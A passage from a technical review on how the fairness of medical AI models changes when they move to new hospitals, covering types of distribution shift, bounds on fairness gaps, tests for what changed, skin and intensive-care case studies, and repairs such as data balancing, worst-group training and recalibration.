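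The split shows who was affected but not why. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same study, attributes the increases to a shift in the model's operating point, which is its balance between true and false positives. The choice of cut-off may have caused that shift. The researchers generally chose the cut-off with the best F1 score for each dataset, and X-rays with no disease make up 39.8% of MIMIC-CXR but only 10.0% of CheXpert. When the positive label is more common, the best F1 score usually comes from flagging more people, which raises the false-positive rate in every group. Evaluators should therefore also split the gap using the original cut-off.

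### What can differ between two sites

To go further, the evaluator needs a picture of what causes what. A *causal graph* shows each variable as a point and draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. In diagnosis, the disease $Y$ affects the image $X$, and a protected attribute $A$ such as age can affect both. (In predicting future risk, the arrow between $X$ and $Y$ usually runs the other way, because risk factors such as smoking come before the disease.)

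Schrouff and colleagues add a variable $S$ for the site. An arrow from $S$ to another variable means that the variable's distribution can differ between the sites even among people with the same values of its other direct causes.

| Type of shift | Arrow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | $S \to A$ | The second hospital has older patients |
| Covariate | $S \to X$ | The second hospital uses a different camera |
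| Label | $S \to Y$ | The disease is more common among patients of the same age, or doctors diagnose it differently |
| Compound | Several | A new device changes the images and also attracts different patients |

A hospital with older patients will have more heart disease and different-looking X-rays. But if age accounts for both differences, the only arrow from $S$ goes to age.

Researchers use these names differently. Chen and colleagues use "covariate shift" only when people in the same group with the same features have the same risk at both sites. A new camera can violate that condition, because the same pixels may then indicate a different risk.

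### When a gap should stay the same

The graph can show which fairness gaps should survive a move. Let $V$ stand for everything the model uses to make a prediction. Schrouff and colleagues list two conditions from earlier work:

- The demographic parity gap stays the same if $V$ has the same distribution at both sites within each group.
- The equalized odds gap stays the same if $V$ has the same distribution at both sites among the ill people in each group, and also among the healthy people in each group.

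For a model that diagnoses disease from images, this gives the following results:

| What differs between the sites | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups | Same | Same |
| Only how common the disease is in each group | Can change | Same |
| How ill or healthy people in a group look in the images | Can change | Can change |

The second row assumes that both sites record the disease correctly, since labelling errors can change the measured gap by themselves.

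A proxy is part of $V$, so the conditions apply to it too. Suppose a model infers race from the way pulse oximeters misread dark skin. If a second hospital uses the same oximeters and differs only in how common the disease is in each group, the readings have the same distribution as before within each combination of race and illness, so the equalized odds gap stays the same. If the second hospital has better oximeters, the distribution of readings for ill Black patients changes, so the condition no longer holds and the gap can widen or narrow.

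Neither condition guarantees that the model is safe to use. In the worked example, when the groups' prevalences swapped, the group-aware model's equalized odds gap did not change, and its demographic parity gap went from 20.7 points to 0.9 in the other direction. But its risk estimates became badly wrong for both groups.

The conditions must also hold for the groups the evaluator compares. A gap between Black and White patients can change because the Black patients at the second hospital are older, even if the model treats people of the same age equally.

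### How far a gap could move

Before a move, a developer may have no data from the target but some idea of how different it could be. Chen and colleagues worked out how large a gap could become in the worst case. If only the prevalences change, the demographic parity gap between two groups satisfies

$$\text{gap}_T \le \text{gap}_S + \sum_g B_g\,\lvert \text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g \rvert,$$

where $B_g$ is the most by which the prevalence in group $g$ could change.

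Suppose a model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, and that 50% of the first group and 20% of the second are ill. It flags 50% of the first group and 32% of the second, a gap of 18 points. If each group's prevalence could change by up to 10 points, the share flagged in each could change by up to 6 points, so the bound on the gap is 18 + 6 + 6, or 30 points. The gap reaches that size if prevalence rises to 60% in the first group and falls to 10% in the second. If prevalence rises by 10 points in both groups, the gap stays at 18. Chen and colleagues point out that the bound is too pessimistic when the groups change in the same direction.

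The bound also grows with the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, so a more accurate model has a less stable demographic parity gap. This seems to be a weakness of demographic parity rather than of accurate models, since even a perfect model's gap changes with the prevalences.

The bound for covariate shift uses a weight $\omega_g(x)$, which is how common the features $x$ are in group $g$ on the target divided by how common they are on the source. If the model flags a share $\beta_g$ of group $g$ on the source, then

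$$\text{gap}_T \le \text{gap}_S + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\text{Var}(\omega_g)}.$$

Suppose that half the people in a group have features that become 1.2 times as common in the new population, and the other half have features that become 0.8 times as common. The weights are then 1.2 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.04. If the model flags half the group, the group can add up to 10 percentage points to the gap. If the model flags a tenth, the group can add at most 6. Fairness is therefore most sensitive to a move to a new population in groups where the model flags about half the people.

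This second bound has limited use once the hospital has data on its own patients' features, because the hospital can run the model and measure the demographic parity gap without knowing who is ill. Chen and colleagues also give a bound for equal opportunity, which is more useful at that stage because the hospital can't measure a true-positive rate until it knows the outcomes.

Real data only roughly satisfy the assumptions. In Chen and colleagues' tests on census data, the prevalence bound overestimated the change in the demographic parity gap from 2014 to 2018 but had the right order of magnitude. For moves between states, the covariate bound was useful for only some choices of cut-off. Neither bound covers a compound shift, and their sum is not a valid bound for one either.

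### Testing what changed

Once the hospital has data from both sites, it can test which variables differ between them. Yang and colleagues did this for their X-ray collections and found statistically significant differences in everything they tested, including how common the diseases were and what the images looked like. This result is hard to use because, with hundreds of thousands of images, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. A simple comparison also does not separate a direct effect of the site from an indirect one, such as a site having more heart disease because its patients are older.

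Schrouff and colleagues address the second problem by making a variable's causes match across sites before comparing it. For each variable, an evaluator takes these steps:

1. Use the causal graph to list the variable's direct causes.
2. If it has none, as with age, compare the two sites directly.
3. Otherwise, train a classifier to predict from those causes which site a person comes from.
4. Use the classifier's output to weight the people at each site so that the causes have the same distribution at both. People whose values are rare at their site get more weight.
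5. Compare the variable's weighted average at the two sites.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on many resamples of the data. If the averages differ by more than chance would produce, draw an arrow from $S$ to the variable.

Suppose that, at both hospitals, a disease affects 10% of people under 60 and 30% of older people. Half the first hospital's patients are over 60, so 20% of its patients have the disease. At the second hospital, 80% are over 60, so 26% have it. If we weight each hospital's patients so that half are over 60, the rate is 20% at both. The site affects patients' ages, but there is no sign that it affects the disease in any other way.

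An image has too many pixels to compare one by one, so Schrouff and colleagues reduced each case to the output of a model they had trained on the source data to predict the condition. This output keeps the parts of the image that matter for diagnosis, but the test cannot detect any difference that the output leaves out.

They checked the method on skin data where they knew the answer. When they compared random parts of the source with each other, the false alarm rate ranged from 2% to 8.5%, close to the intended 5%. They then removed some of the younger acne patients, and the test correctly detected changes in age and acne and none in the images.

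In another check, Schrouff and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses at random. The test indicated a change in how common 19 of the 27 diagnoses were, but no change in the images. They count the result for the images as correct because they had not altered any. But the images belonging to each diagnosis had changed, since a case labelled as acne could now show any condition. The test probably missed this because it compares averages over all the diagnoses, where such changes can cancel out. It may therefore be poor at detecting labelling errors.

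### Skin conditions in four countries

Schrouff and colleagues used the method to investigate the skin model that became less fair in Colombia. The model uses photographs, age and sex to classify each case as one of 26 conditions or "other". The table gives the percentage of cases in which the correct answer was among the model's top three. The last column gives results for a second target, skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

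| Age | United States (source) | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |

In Colombia, accuracy fell by 6.7 points for the youngest adults and 18.9 points for the oldest. By the decomposition above, the difference between these two drops accounts for almost all of the 12.86-point gap. A model can become much less fair by one attribute while staying about as fair by another. Here, the gap between groups of skin types was 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia, although the US test set contained only 53 cases with the darkest skin types.

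The tests showed that the site affected all three parts of the graph. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 versus 40. After weighting for age and sex, three of the 27 diagnoses were still more common at one site than the other. The images still differed after weighting for diagnosis as well. For example, among women over 65 with a common benign growth, the median number of photographs per case was three in the United States and five in Colombia.

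None of the conditions for a stable gap holds in a compound shift like this, so the larger gap is unsurprising. But the tests don't show how much each change contributed. Differences in how common the skin conditions were cannot be the whole explanation, because the age pattern also changed within single skin conditions. For the benign growth, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States, though this comparison included few cases. The tests also don't show whether the model's use of age made the gap worse. To find out, one could train a version without age as an input and compare its gap in Colombia, although a network may also infer age from the skin.

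The US and Australian data also differ in how diagnoses were made, which the method cannot detect. Clinicians supplied the US diagnoses, while biopsies confirmed some of the Australian ones. If older patients have biopsies more often, the standard for a correct diagnosis differs by age, and part of the 21-point gap could come from the labels. Finding this out requires knowing how each clinic made its diagnoses.

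### Intensive care

The second case used records from one Boston hospital with separate intensive care units for different kinds of patient. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict who would stay more than three days, using 17,641 patients in the general units, and tested it on 10,442 in the cardiac units. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

| Age | General units (source) | Cardiac units (target) |
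|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| 30–44 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| 45–64 | 78.8 | 83.2 |
| 65–89 | 76.6 | 77.2 |

The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and cardiac units, so reporting only that figure would hide a change in how accuracy varied by age. The model's accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was about average in the general units and well above average in the cardiac units.

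This difference affects whether a correction works in a new population. The researchers adjusted the model's predictions to meet equalized odds across age groups in the general units, and the accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points and the equalized odds gap rose from about 5 points to 16. The correction was suited to the model's errors in the general units, but its errors in the cardiac units followed a different pattern.

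The tests again pointed to a compound shift. Cardiac patients were older, more often male, and had different earlier illnesses and treatments. The tests found no direct effect of the unit on laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or on length of stay (p = 0.18), but this is weak evidence that there was none. Given a patient's age, sex, illnesses and treatments, a classifier could identify the type of unit correctly 87% of the time. When patient populations overlap so little, a few unusual patients get very large weights and the test loses power, as Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge. They advise using the method to find possible problems, not to certify that something has stayed the same.

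They also think the graph is missing the main cause, which is the reason for a patient's admission. This reason affects the treatments, the test results and the length of stay, but the model did not have it. Weighting on the recorded variables cannot fully correct for its absence.

### Dividing the change among several causes

After a compound shift, the hospital will want to know which change caused the most harm. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a way to estimate this for models that outline lesions on scans. The researchers weight the source cases so that one part of the data, such as how experts draw the outlines, resembles the target while the scanner's effect stays the same. The model's performance on the weighted cases is an estimate of how it would perform if only that part had changed.

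How much each change contributes to the gap depends on the order of the changes. Suppose the fairness gap is 2 points at the source, 5 with only the new scanner, 4 with only the new labels, and 12 with both. If the scanner changes first, it adds 3 points and the labels add 7. If the labels change first, they add 2 points and the scanner adds 8. A common solution is to average over the orders, which attributes 5.5 points to the scanner and 4.5 to the labels. The paper is about overall performance, but an evaluator could do the same calculation for each group and subtract the results.

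All the methods so far require the evaluator to choose the groups in advance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a two-stage test for cases where the affected group is unknown. It first checks whether performance has fallen unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup. It then tests whether a change in the inputs or in their relationship to the outcome could explain the fall, and which variables were involved.

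### Gaps that the best possible model would have

A model can show a gap on the target even when nothing is wrong with it. Pfohl and colleagues studied the best possible model for a given set of inputs, under several assumptions about how groups differ. They found that this model was not guaranteed to perform equally across groups under any of those assumptions.

A fairness gap can change even if people with the same features have the same risk in every group. Suppose half of group A has a 10% risk of illness and the other half has a 90% risk, while everyone in group B has a 30% risk. The best yes-or-no prediction is wrong for 10% of group A and 30% of group B. A developer cannot lower group B's error rate without new information about the people in it. If group A's patients at another hospital mostly have risks near 50%, the gap there will be very different, even though the model is still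 the best possible.

Pfohl and colleagues therefore suggest adding a weighted comparison to the usual results by group. The evaluator chooses a control variable $V$ that might explain the gap, such as age, and weights the whole population so that $V$ has the same distribution as in group $a$. The statistic is

$$T_a = M(\text{group } a) - M(\text{population, weighted to match group } a),$$

where $M$ is a performance measure. Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with their value of $V$ belongs to group $a$. If $T_a$ is zero, the distribution of $V$ can account for the group's different performance.

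Suppose that in both groups, a model finds 90% of ill people under 60 and 70% of ill people over 60. The groups have equal numbers of ill people, and 20% of the ill people in group A are over 60, compared with 80% in group B. The true-positive rate is therefore 86% in group A and 74% in group B, a gap of 12 points. When the evaluator weights all the ill people to match the ages of those in group B, the rate is also 74%, so $T_B$ is zero and age accounts for the whole gap.

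$T_a$ can understate the difference between groups. Suppose the model found only 60% of the older ill people in group B, 10 points fewer than in group A. Group B's rate would be 66%. The weighted population's rate would be 67.6%, because most of the older ill people in the population belong to group B, so $T_B$ would be only −1.6 points. Weighting only group A to match group B's ages gives 74%, which is 8 points above group B's rate. This direct comparison can produce extreme weights when few people in one group resemble those in the other, as Pfohl and colleagues explain. An evaluator could use $T_a$ to test for a difference and, if the groups overlap enough, the direct comparison to judge its size.

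### What a weighted comparison assumes

The choice of control variable depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues worked out when three common choices can account for a gap:

| Control variable | Accounts for the gap if |
|---|---|
| The model's input features | People with the same features have the same risk in every group, and the model does not use the group |
| The true outcome | Ill people look the same in every group, healthy people do too, and the model does not use the group |
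| The model's risk score | The same score means the same risk in every group |

If a gap remains after controlling for the outcome, either the illness looks different in one group or the model uses group membership to make its predictions. The comparison cannot distinguish these two causes.

A result of zero can also mean several things. If a model does badly on older patients because the training data included few of them, controlling for age will "explain" the gap, even though more data might remove it. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish a gap caused by a poor model from one that even the best model would have.

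Controlling for the features is nearly useless when they reveal the group, as a chest X-ray usually reveals sex. Few women's X-rays resemble men's, so weighting the population to match the women mostly selects the women again, and the statistic will be close to zero whatever the model does. An evaluator who suspects that a model infers sex or race from images should instead control for a few recorded variables, such as age and severity.

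Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to Californian census data to compare racial and ethnic groups. Inputs other than race and ethnicity explained more of the differences in performance between groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance. Giving the model each person's race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group but improved the income predictions only slightly. In these data, race therefore carries information about insurance that the other inputs lack, so a developer who trains for accuracy should expect the model to use it.

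### Patients missing from the data

Weighting cannot correct for people who never entered the data unless the evaluator knows why they are missing. Suppose 20% of each group has a disease, but half the ill people in group B never reach a clinic. For every 1,000 people in group B, the records include 100 who are ill and 800 who are healthy, so the disease appears to affect 11% of group B. A model trained on these records can be perfectly calibrated on them and still understate the risk in group B as a whole. A test at another clinic with the same barriers to care would not reveal the problem.

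In this example the measured true-positive rate is still correct, because the ill people who reached the clinic are typical of those who did not. It would be wrong if mild cases were more likely to be missing. Suppose half of all cases are severe, and the model finds 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones in both groups, so its true-positive rate is 70% in each. If half of group B's mild cases never reach the clinic, the measured rate for group B is 77%, and the model seems to work better for the group with worse access to care. When the model is used at a hospital that everyone can reach, this 7-point gap disappears, although neither the model nor the disease has changed.

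Pfohl and colleagues worked through the combinations of factors that could determine a person's chance of entering the data. If it depends only on the person's features and group, the best model that uses both remains calibrated in the full population. If it depends only on the outcome, that model's scores are wrong, but a given score still means the same risk in every group. If it depends on the outcome together with either the features or the group, the same score can mean different risks in different groups. The evaluator can't tell from the recorded data which case applies, and has to find out how people came to be in the records, for example by comparing the clinic's patients with a survey of the surrounding area.

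### From pattern to cause

An evaluator should first rule out a small sample and faulty labels, because either can produce the same pattern as the other causes. To show that the model relies on race or gender, the evaluator needs to compare it with a model trained without that attribute if the attribute is a recorded input, or with a model that encodes the attribute less strongly if the inputs are images. Several causes can operate at once, so the table can help an evaluator decide what to check next but can't establish the cause.

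| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence interval for the change in the gap includes zero | Small sample | Add confirmed cases from the smallest group |
| Many of the model's apparent errors in one group are mistakes in the records | Labels | Have doctors re-examine random cases from each group at both sites, using the same criteria |
| True-positive and false-positive rates stay the same in each group, but calibration gets worse | Prevalence | Compare how common the outcome is in each group at each site, then see whether the comparison model is better calibrated |
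| True-positive and false-positive rates rise or fall together in every group | Cut-off or scale of the scores | Choose one new cut-off for everyone and measure the gap again |
| The gap closes after weighting for age or severity | Different mix of patients | Check that the groups overlap, and whether more training data would help the patients the model serves badly |
| AUROC falls in one group, and the comparison model's gap changes by a similar amount | Weaker signal | Compare how the illness looks in that group at each site, and try a better measurement |
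| The comparison model's gap changes much less, or the new errors fall mainly on people whose proxy does not match their group | Reliance | Alter the attribute or proxy and see whether predictions change, or use shortcut testing |
| The gap depends on how easily each group can reach the clinic | Missing patients | Compare the records with a survey of the local population |
| Performance falls, but none of the listed groups accounts for it | A group that nobody listed | Search for the affected subgroup with a method such as SHIFT |

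## Choosing, repairing and monitoring a model

Once an evaluator has found a likely cause of a fairness gap, the developer can choose a different model or repair the existing one. Choosing takes less work if several models are available. Yang and colleagues, for example, got smaller gaps at new hospitals by picking the X-ray network that encoded the demographic attribute least. The possible repairs depend mainly on how much the developer knows about the target population.

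### Repairs without data from the target

A developer who sells a model to many hospitals may have no data from most of them. In that case, the developer aims to train a model that works in a range of populations.

*Data balancing* removes the link between the attribute and the outcome from the training data. The developer gives each person with outcome $y$ in group $a$ the weight

$$w(y,a) = \frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y,a)},$$

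where each $P$ is a share of the source population. In the worked example, where 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, ill people get a weight of 0.67 in group A and 2 in group B. Healthy people get 1.14 and 0.89. After weighting, 20% of each group is ill, and the best model for these data is the group-blind one, whose error rate is slightly higher in the source but stays the same if the link reverses.

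Balancing works here because the illness affects the measurement in the same way in both groups and there is no other misleading clue. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested cases where such conditions fail. They trained networks to tell low digits from high ones, and added coloured noise that usually matched the answer. They also trained a language model to predict whether readers found a product review helpful, and added a meaningless ending to common words as the misleading clue. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column gives the equalized odds gap. A subgroup is a combination of the outcome and the clue.

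| Training data | Accuracy on the training mix | Accuracy without the link | Worst subgroup without the link | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, not balanced | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 | 0.54 |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 0.02 |
| Digits, balanced, with a second clue | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 | 0.09 |
| Digits, balanced, colour also depends on the answer | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 0.55 |
| Reviews, link not balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 | 0.54 |
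| Reviews, balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 | 0.06 |

Balancing almost eliminated the gap in the simplest digit task. It did much less when the images also contained a green cross whose position was linked to the answer, because the researchers had balanced only the colour. A hospital that balances its data by race but not by age could have the same problem. Balancing failed completely when the colour depended on both the answer and the hidden attribute, much as a disease can look different in different groups.

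The review task fails for another reason. A review's text comes before readers judge it, just as smoking comes before heart disease, and in such tasks balancing can create links that did not exist. Suppose that half of each group smokes. In group A, 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers become ill, compared with 15% and 5% in group B. If the developer weights the data so that 20% of each group is ill, smokers make up 48% of group A and 53% of group B, so smoking now helps predict the group. If the developer also penalises the model for giving the groups different scores, the model has to discard some of the information about risk that smoking provides. On the reviews, balancing with such a penalty gave lower accuracy than a similar penalty alone.

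Adding a penalty to balanced data had mixed effects in the digit tasks too. It greatly improved the worst subgroup's accuracy when the colour also depended on the answer, but reduced that accuracy to chance when the images contained the green cross. A developer therefore needs a causal graph of the task before combining balancing with a penalty.

*Worst-group training* accepts the links in the data but protects the subgroup that the model serves worst. The best-known version is GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss in subgroup $g$ of a model with weights $\theta$, it solves

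$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

In practice, training gives more weight to whichever subgroups currently have the highest loss. In the worked example, the subgroups could be the ill and the healthy people in each group. The cut-off with the lowest worst-case error is then 0 for everyone, which misses 15.9% of ill people and flags 15.9% of healthy people in both groups. The model's error rate is therefore 15.9% whatever the proportions of these four subgroups. But the group-blind model has a lower overall error rate until about a third of the population is ill.

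Worst-group training protects only against changes in the mix of people found in the source data. An and colleagues point out that such methods do not cover target images unlike any in the source, such as those from a new scanner.

*Adversarial training* hides the attribute from the network's features. It uses a second prediction layer, as shortcut testing does. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the backbone, $\phi$ those of the disease layer and $\psi$ those of the attribute layer. The objective is

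$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\,\max_{\psi}\;\bigl[L_{\text{disease}}(\theta,\phi) - \lambda\,L_{\text{attribute}}(\theta,\psi)\bigr].$$

This reverses the attribute layer's corrections to the backbone, as a negative $\lambda$ does in shortcut testing. Here, a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on hiding the attribute. The method adapts DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks), in which the second layer predicts which site an image came from. DANN itself therefore needs images from the target, but not their diagnoses.

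Removing all information about the attribute can also remove information that helps detect the disease. In the worked example, 75% of ill people belong to group A, so any feature that detects illness also reveals something about the group. A developer can reduce this problem by hiding the attribute separately among ill and healthy people, which corresponds to equalized odds instead of demographic parity.

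An and colleagues added DANN to two fairness methods in their face experiment. On the new collection, the gap between racial groups fell from 9.8 to 8.3 points with one method and from 7.3 to 5.3 with the other. The results varied by about two points between runs, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. Accuracy stayed at about 74%. On the computer-generated shapes of unfamiliar size, DANN improved neither fairness nor accuracy.

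### Changing the images

Some repairs change the training images but not the training objective. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and warped chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR to make it harder for a network to pick up demographic clues. This method does not require knowing any patient's race, age or sex.

| | AUROC for recognising the attribute | Gap in error rate (points) |
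|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.95 to 0.83 (Black patients) | 5.5 to 5.2 |
| Age | 0.97 to 0.84 (under 40) | 20.8 to 17.9 |
| Sex | 0.992 to 0.986 | 2.7 to 2.1 |

All three gaps narrowed, but their confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Removing the network's access to demographic shortcuts also doesn't explain the narrowing well. The gap by sex shrank most in relative terms even though sex remained almost perfectly readable, and the gap by race hardly changed although race became much harder to read. General robustness may be a better explanation. The average AUROC for the radiological findings fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.724.

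A hospital that cannot retrain a model can still use this method by running the model on 12 distorted copies of each X-ray and averaging the predictions. In Wang and colleagues' test, this narrowed the race gap in error rate from 5.5 to 4.7 points but widened the gap in positive predictive value from 4.4 to 6.0.

Another approach is to generate images for groups with few real ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairGen*, trained an image generator partly on doctors' choices between pairs of images, then added its output to the training data of disease classifiers. Only about 230 of the 2,150 photographs in their skin dataset showed dark skin. With the generated images, the classifier's equal opportunity score (lower is fairer) fell from 7.56 to 2.70.

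On three outside collections, the method improved some fairness measures but was not best on all of them. In blinded comparisons, experts judged that the generated image showed the disease better than its counterpart in 85% of skin comparisons but only 25% of brain-scan comparisons. A generator trained on few examples of a disease in one group may depict it incorrectly, and a classifier trained on its images would learn the error.

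### Repairs with patients but no outcomes

A hospital usually has its patients' records long before it knows which of them became ill. It can use those records to correct a model if the illness has become more or less common in each group but still looks the same.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, apply a standard correction to each group separately. If the model gives someone a risk of $p$, and the prevalence in that person's group is $\pi_S$ in the source and $\pi_T$ in the target, the corrected risk is

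$$p_T = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)}, \qquad w_1 = \frac{\pi_T}{\pi_S}, \quad w_0 = \frac{1-\pi_T}{1-\pi_S}.$$

When the prevalences swap in the worked example, the prevalence in group B rises from 10% to 30%. The weights are then 3 and 0.78, and applying them changes a stated risk of 20% to the true risk of 49%. Correcting both groups lowers the group-aware model's error rate from 13.6% back to 10.4%.

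The hospital can estimate the new prevalence from the share of people the model flags. In group B, the model has a true-positive rate of 46.1% and a false-positive rate of 1.8%. It flags 6.2% of the group in the source and 15.1% in the target, so

$$\pi_T = \frac{0.151 - 0.018}{0.461 - 0.018} = 0.30.$$

Asiaee and Aryan use a method like this and a second one that starts with a guess at the prevalence, corrects everyone's risk, takes the average corrected risk as the next guess, and repeats. The hospital can also use the estimated prevalences and the source error rates to predict the model's overall error before any outcomes arrive.

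The correction can do harm if the illness looks different in the target population. Suppose the prevalence in group B is still 10% but the illness shows up less clearly, as in the last variant of the worked example. The group-aware model then flags only 4.4% of the group. The formula would give a prevalence of about 6%, so the correction would lower the predicted risk for everyone in group B. The model would then find only 19% of the group's ill people, down from an already low 27%.

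Asiaee and Aryan tested the method on artificial data and on real datasets that they resampled to fit their assumption, so the results do not show how often real populations meet that assumption. They used the method mainly to restore demographic parity, by correcting the risks and then setting a separate cut-off for each group. On the artificial data, this reduced the gap between groups in the share flagged from 10.6 points to 2.0. Separate cut-offs without the correction reduced it nearly as much, to 2.3. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points, and the equalized odds gap rose from 2.9 points to about 15. A hospital that needs accurate risks would do better to use the correction without the demographic parity step. With or without that step, the hospital has to know each patient's group.

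When the images themselves look different, a hospital could try the balanced self-training that An and colleagues used on faces. It adds the following term to the training loss:

$$L = \sum_{y,a} \lambda_{a}^{y} L_{a}^{y}.$$

$L_a^y$ measures how much the network's predictions for distorted images differ from its confident predictions for the originals, among people in group $a$ to whom it assigns outcome $y$. The weight $\lambda_a^y$ is larger when the network has few confident predictions for that subgroup. The gap on the new face collection was 5.7 points with these weights and 7.7 points with equal weights.

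This method needs distortions that resemble the differences between the source and target images. When An and colleagues used only cropping and flipping, accuracy on the new collection was 77% instead of 86%, although the gap between groups remained small. The network's initial predictions must also be mostly right, because training on its own confident mistakes would reinforce them. The theory behind the method assumes that the network is wrong about fewer than a third of each subgroup across the two populations, which a hospital cannot check without outcome data.

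### When only the mix of groups will change

Sometimes a developer expects the new population to have different proportions of, say, Black and White patients, but the same kinds of people within each group. Such a shift cannot change the fairness gap between those two groups, but it can change the gap between women and men.

Suppose a model detects illness in 80% of ill White women, 60% of ill Black women and 75% of ill men of either race. If a fifth of the ill women are Black, it detects illness in 76% of ill women, 1 point higher than for men. If three fifths are Black, the rate for women falls to 68%, 7 points lower than for men.

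*Fairness guarantees under demographic shift* (Giguere et al., 2022) presents a method for this situation. The developer states a range for each group's share of the population and a limit on unfairness. The algorithm weights the source data to represent the possible mixes of groups. It returns a model only if a statistical test shows, with high confidence, that the model stays within the limit for every mix. With a limit of 5 points, the model above could pass only if at most half of the ill women were Black, and somewhat fewer after allowing for sampling error.

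The guarantee holds only if features and outcomes have the same distribution as before within each group. A different scanner or a change in how common the disease is among Black women would void it. An and colleagues also note that weighting cannot represent people missing from the source.

### Repairs with outcomes from the target

With outcomes from its own patients, a hospital can measure the model's errors and correct them without having to assume what has changed. The simplest correction is *recalibration*, which changes the risks but not the model behind them. According to *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a model can remain good at distinguishing ill from healthy patients at a new hospital while its calibration gets worse. One common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in

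$$\text{new log-odds} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{old log-odds}.$$

Another, isotonic regression, fits any curve that never falls, which is more flexible but needs more patients.

A single correction for all patients may leave the unfairness in place. When the prevalences swap in the worked example, the group-aware model's average predicted risk is about 19%, while 20% of people are ill. A hospital that looked only at this average would see almost nothing to correct, because the overstated risk in group A nearly offsets the understated risk in group B. The hospital has to fit a separate correction for each group, lowering the log-odds by 1.35 in group A and raising them by 1.35 in group B. For a small group, estimating $\alpha$ alone is more stable than estimating both numbers.

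Recalibration can't help when the signal is weaker in one group, because it doesn't improve how well the model ranks people within that group. The hospital then needs a better measurement or a model trained on local data.

Researchers argue for local training of models that screen X-rays of gold miners in southern Africa. Many former miners have tuberculosis, silicosis (lung scarring from silica dust) or both, and the two can look alike on an X-ray. *The Case for Local AI Development* (Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best existing system had an AUROC above 0.98 for separating diseased lungs from normal ones, but 0.81 for identifying tuberculosis among patients who might also have silicosis.

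The researchers then ran a public tuberculosis model on about 2,000 X-rays of miners and on an international dataset with no African patients. They plotted the model's features on a two-dimensional map, where similar X-rays appear close together. The international X-rays separated into those with and without tuberculosis. The miners' X-rays formed one cluster that mixed the two, and even those without tuberculosis were closer to the international cases with the disease than to those without it. Halving the image resolution reduced accuracy for silicosis by up to 5% but did not harm detection of tuberculosis.

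Terespolsky and colleagues conclude that adapting an international model is not enough and that public institutions in the region should develop their own. Their evidence supports the need for local testing more strongly than the need for local development. The map does not measure errors, different X-ray equipment could explain part of the separation, and the paper does not give the accuracy of a locally trained model for comparison. Local training also doesn't prevent shortcuts. In another of their experiments, a model with 95% accuracy focused on a letter "J" printed on the X-ray, while a model with 80% accuracy focused on the diseased area.

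Retraining a model on more suitable data can improve it without making it work equally well for every group. In the opioid study by Naderalvojoud and colleagues, retraining on veterans' records improved the model overall but did not remove its largest gap between groups.

### Should the model use the attribute?

Several of these repairs hide race or sex from the model, while others need it. People who want to remove the attribute can point out that its link with the outcome depends on local circumstances, and that a developer cannot check that link in every hospital that buys the model. They can argue that a steady error rate, like the group-blind model's in the worked example, justifies a small loss of accuracy at the first hospital.

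One objection to the group-blind model is that it is stable but still wrong about people's risks. If the illness really is more common in one group, for whatever reason, a model without group membership as an input will give that group's members risk estimates that are too low.

Removing the attribute's influence can also make groups equal by making the model worse. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond hair was much more common among women. They compared ordinary training with training on balanced data and with training that penalised scores for depending on gender among people with the same hair colour.

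| | Accuracy | Worst subgroup's accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

The penalty closed the gap almost completely, but the worst subgroup's accuracy halved. Since the gap was close to zero, the network must have been about equally bad at recognising one of the two hair colours in both genders. The size of the fall is uncertain because the worst subgroup's accuracy varied by about 17 points between runs. Even so, a developer should not judge a repair by the gap alone, because balancing left a larger gap but gave the worst subgroup far higher accuracy.

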